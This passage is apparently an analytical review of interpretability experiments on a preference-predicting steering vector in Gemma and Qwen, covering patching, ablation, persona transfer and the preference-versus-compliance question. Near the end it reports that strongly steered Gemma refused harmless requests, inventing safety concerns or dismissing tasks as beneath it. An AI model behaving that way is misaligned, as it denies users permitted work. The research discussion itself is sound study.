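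Patching the activations at all layers at once changed 56.9% of the answers. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, almost no answers changed up to layer 24. The rate rose over layers 25 to 27, stayed above half from 28 to 34, and fell to nearly zero at 35, presumably because later tokens had already received the information they use from the marker. The range where patching works begins just after the range where steering the task tokens works, as the account predicts.

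The marker's contents are less clear. In a smaller experiment, patching changed 84% of the answers when both prompts contained the same tasks, and 75% when the labels changed from A and B to 1 and 2. The rate fell to 31% when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the marker stores both the chosen task's position and its identity, and that these agree when the same tasks are present.

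Reversing the order of the tasks should show whether the activations carry the chosen task's position or its identity. Suppose Gemma prefers a maths problem in both orders. Moving activations from the prompt where the problem comes second to the one where it comes first will then change the answer only if they carry "choose the second task" rather than "choose the maths problem". The lower rate for unrelated tasks could mean that identity matters in some other way, or that the moved activations fit the new prompt less well.

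Patching also replaces all 5,376 activations at the marker, so it can't show that the preference vector carries the choice. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) points out that a layer may matter in a patching test because it routes information without storing it as a direction that researchers can manipulate. A more specific test would copy only the component along the preference vector.

Gilg and colleagues fit a separate probe at every layer. Their evidence for transfer to left-out topics and other personas comes mainly from the vector at layer 32, and their evidence for control from the vector at layer 23. The probes fall into two families, one for layers 2 to 17 and another for layers 29 to 59. Directions within the later family have cosines of at least 0.5, while directions from different families are close to perpendicular. Layer 23 lies between the two families. The researchers treat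 the layer-23 and layer-32 vectors as one shared axis, which would be more convincing if the layer-32 vector also steered choices when added at layer 23.

### A better probe that doesn't steer

Gilg and colleagues also steered Qwen-3.5-122B with the preference vector, but found no effect comparable to the one on Gemma at any layer they tried. Yet the Qwen probe predicts the utilities of new tasks better than the Gemma probe does. How well a probe predicts utilities is therefore a poor guide to whether steering will work.

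This pilot used ten pairs, which are too few to rule out a modest effect, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model's architecture is the reason. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, and steering along a single direction tends to be weak in such models.

Steering results for related directions also vary between models that don't have this architecture. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had seven models write about two meaningless "zones", such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. While a model processed the text about one zone, they added a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant passages. Then they turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. To rule out an effect of the words, they also ran a version in which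 the text was identical in all conditions, though the models could still draw on stored computations from the steered text. Five of the seven tended to choose the zone with the more positive steering, but the effect wasn't robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

Berg and Kaiser steered Gemma at layer 31, the middle of the model. If their direction behaves like the preference vector, layer 31 was too late to steer, and layer 23 might have given a different result. A failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence against a direction. But the choice of layer doesn't explain the result of the Qwen-3.5-122B pilot, which tried several layers.

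*Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports the opposite pattern when steering which of two documents a model uses as the source for its answer. In a Qwen model, the share of answers from the second document rose from 51.5% to 74.7% with positive steering and fell to 32.2% with negative steering, while a matched random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. In Gemma, steering changed the source in only 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction. Neither model family is consistently easier to steer, and success on one kind of choice doesn't predict success on another.

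### Many directions can do the same job

If Gemma relied on the preference vector alone, removing it should disrupt its choices. Gilg and colleagues subtracted the activations' component along the vector at every token and asked Gemma to choose again. It made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs, even when they removed the component at layer 23. When they removed a random direction instead, it made the same choice in only 75–96% of pairs.

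The researchers think that the model computes its choice along many directions and can manage without this one. But the comparison with random directions isn't quite fair. Subtracting a component changes the activations by

(v·h)v

so the size of the change depends on how far the activations already extend along v. A random direction in 5,376 dimensions typically contains about 1.4% of the activations' length. If the activations extend much less along the preference vector, removing it is a smaller intervention.

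By the same calculation, steering at 6% of the average activation length adds a vector about four times as large as the activation's typical component along a random direction. This may be much larger than any difference between two tasks that occurs without steering. If steering changes the choice, that shows the vector can influence it, but not how much the vector contributes to ordinary choices. Researchers could test this by adding only the difference in score between two real tasks and measuring how often the answer changes.

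A successful steering test doesn't single out one direction either. For small changes, the effect of steering on the log-odds of choosing a task is approximately

c·m·(g·v)

where g is a list of how strongly each activation affects those log-odds. Every vector v with the same value of g·v has the same effect, and in 5,376 dimensions there are infinitely many. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. A vector doesn't even need to be close to g to work. One with a cosine of only 0.2 to g would have about 15 times the effect of a typical random vector.

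Venkatesh and Kurapath compared steering vectors built by two different methods for traits such as politeness. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions but produced similar text. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54, but the resulting text differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Similar results could also mean that neither vector changed the text much, so the mathematical argument is stronger than this example.

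Gilg and colleagues accept that their vector isn't unique, since probes they trained after removing it still predicted utilities on familiar topics. They claim only that some direction both predicts and steers preferences.

### One vector under six personas

Whether the probe's direction affects choices matters for the claim that personas share a representation of preference. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma with the Assistant's vector while it played each of the six other personas. The probability of choosing the steered task rose from 0.05 to 0.95 on average, and the increase ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across personas. Steering only one task produced about half the average increase. The vector influences choices under every persona tested, including the evil one, whose utilities it predicts poorly.

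But two personas can respond to the same vector without sharing a representation. Suppose the Assistant's choices depend on one direction and the evil persona's on another, perpendicular to it. A vector halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so steering along it affects each persona 71% as strongly as steering along that persona's own direction. The difference would be hard to notice when steering is strong enough to push the choice probability almost to 0 or 1.

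A probe trained only on the Assistant might pick up both directions if they predict the same utilities in its training data. This is a realistic possibility because the second direction found in Gemma tracked the personas' utilities about as well as the first. Researchers could test it by fitting a vector to each persona, removing the part along the Assistant's vector, and steering with the remainder. If the remainder still controlled that persona's choices but had little effect on the Assistant's, the model would have some mechanism specific to that persona.

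### Preference or compliance?

One objection is that a vector that predicts and steers choices might make the model comply more with its persona prompt rather than represent preference. Gilg and colleagues give six replies, but acknowledge that these don't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out.

The most direct evidence on whether the vector increases compliance with the prompt comes from steering the evil persona. Gemma chose whichever task the researchers boosted, including helpful ones that the prompt tells it to despise. This rules out a general signal to obey the prompt, which should push the persona towards the harmful task wherever it is added. It doesn't rule out a signal attached to each task that marks how well the task fits the prompt. Adding such a signal to a helpful task would make the task seem suitable for the evil persona, so the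 persona would choose it.

Gilg and colleagues also moved the evil persona's prompt to an earlier message, followed by the reply "Understood." Steering both tasks still moved the choice probability from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when the prompt and the tasks shared a message. The effect doesn't depend on the prompt and the tasks being in the same message. But the prompt remains in the conversation and Gemma still plays the character, so a signal for how well a task fits the prompt would still be present.

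Two replies rely on how well the probe predicts choices. First, the Assistant's probe transfers to the characters trained into Llama-3.1-8B, which have no persona prompt to comply with, though a fixed score could also produce this result. Second, the probe tracks Gemma's choices when wishes conflict and the prompt doesn't specify which takes priority. But the published correlation includes tasks that match only one wish, and for those tasks the prompt does determine which wish applies.

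Gilg and colleagues say that the fifth reply is an argument, not a result. They trained the probe without any persona prompt, so nothing in training rewarded it for detecting compliance with one. They concede that a compliance feature could still correlate with the Assistant's preferences. Such a correlation seems quite likely, because every training item is a request and Gemma's least preferred tasks are mostly ones it tends to refuse. A direction that represents willingness to comply could therefore predict many of the Assistant's utilities.

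The last reply addresses that possibility. In open-ended conversations without a persona prompt, strong steering in either direction made Gemma refuse requests. In the negative direction it invented safety concerns about harmless tasks, and in the positive direction it dismissed some tasks as beneath it. A simple compliance signal shouldn't cause refusals in both directions, though the evidence for the positive direction is a few examples at high strength. The vector can also affect safety-relevant behaviour, including refusals.

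A reader of the first report suggested that the vector might instead mark whatever the model is likely to write about next. The author replied that the probe scores each task on its own, when there is no choice to make. That reply works for the probe's predictions, although even a task shown alone is what the model will write about next. It doesn't cover steering, which takes place in a prompt where two tasks compete for attention.

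Asking which option a model would rather avoid could show whether the direction affects preference or only attention. When Berg and Kaiser asked this about zones, the effect reversed in every model that had shown one. If the direction had only drawn attention to a zone, the model should have named that zone in answer to both questions. The same test would work for tasks, by asking Gemma which one it would rather not do.

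Berg and Kaiser also tested whose preference their direction affects. In three models, steering a passage about another person's visit to a zone moved the model's own choice about as much as steering a passage about its own visit. Steering also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had never visited either zone, would choose. They conclude that the steering mostly gives the zone itself a value, which anyone choosing would take into account. Researchers could test whether the same is true of Gemma's preference vector by using it to boost one task, then asking the model which task a person with different tastes would pick.
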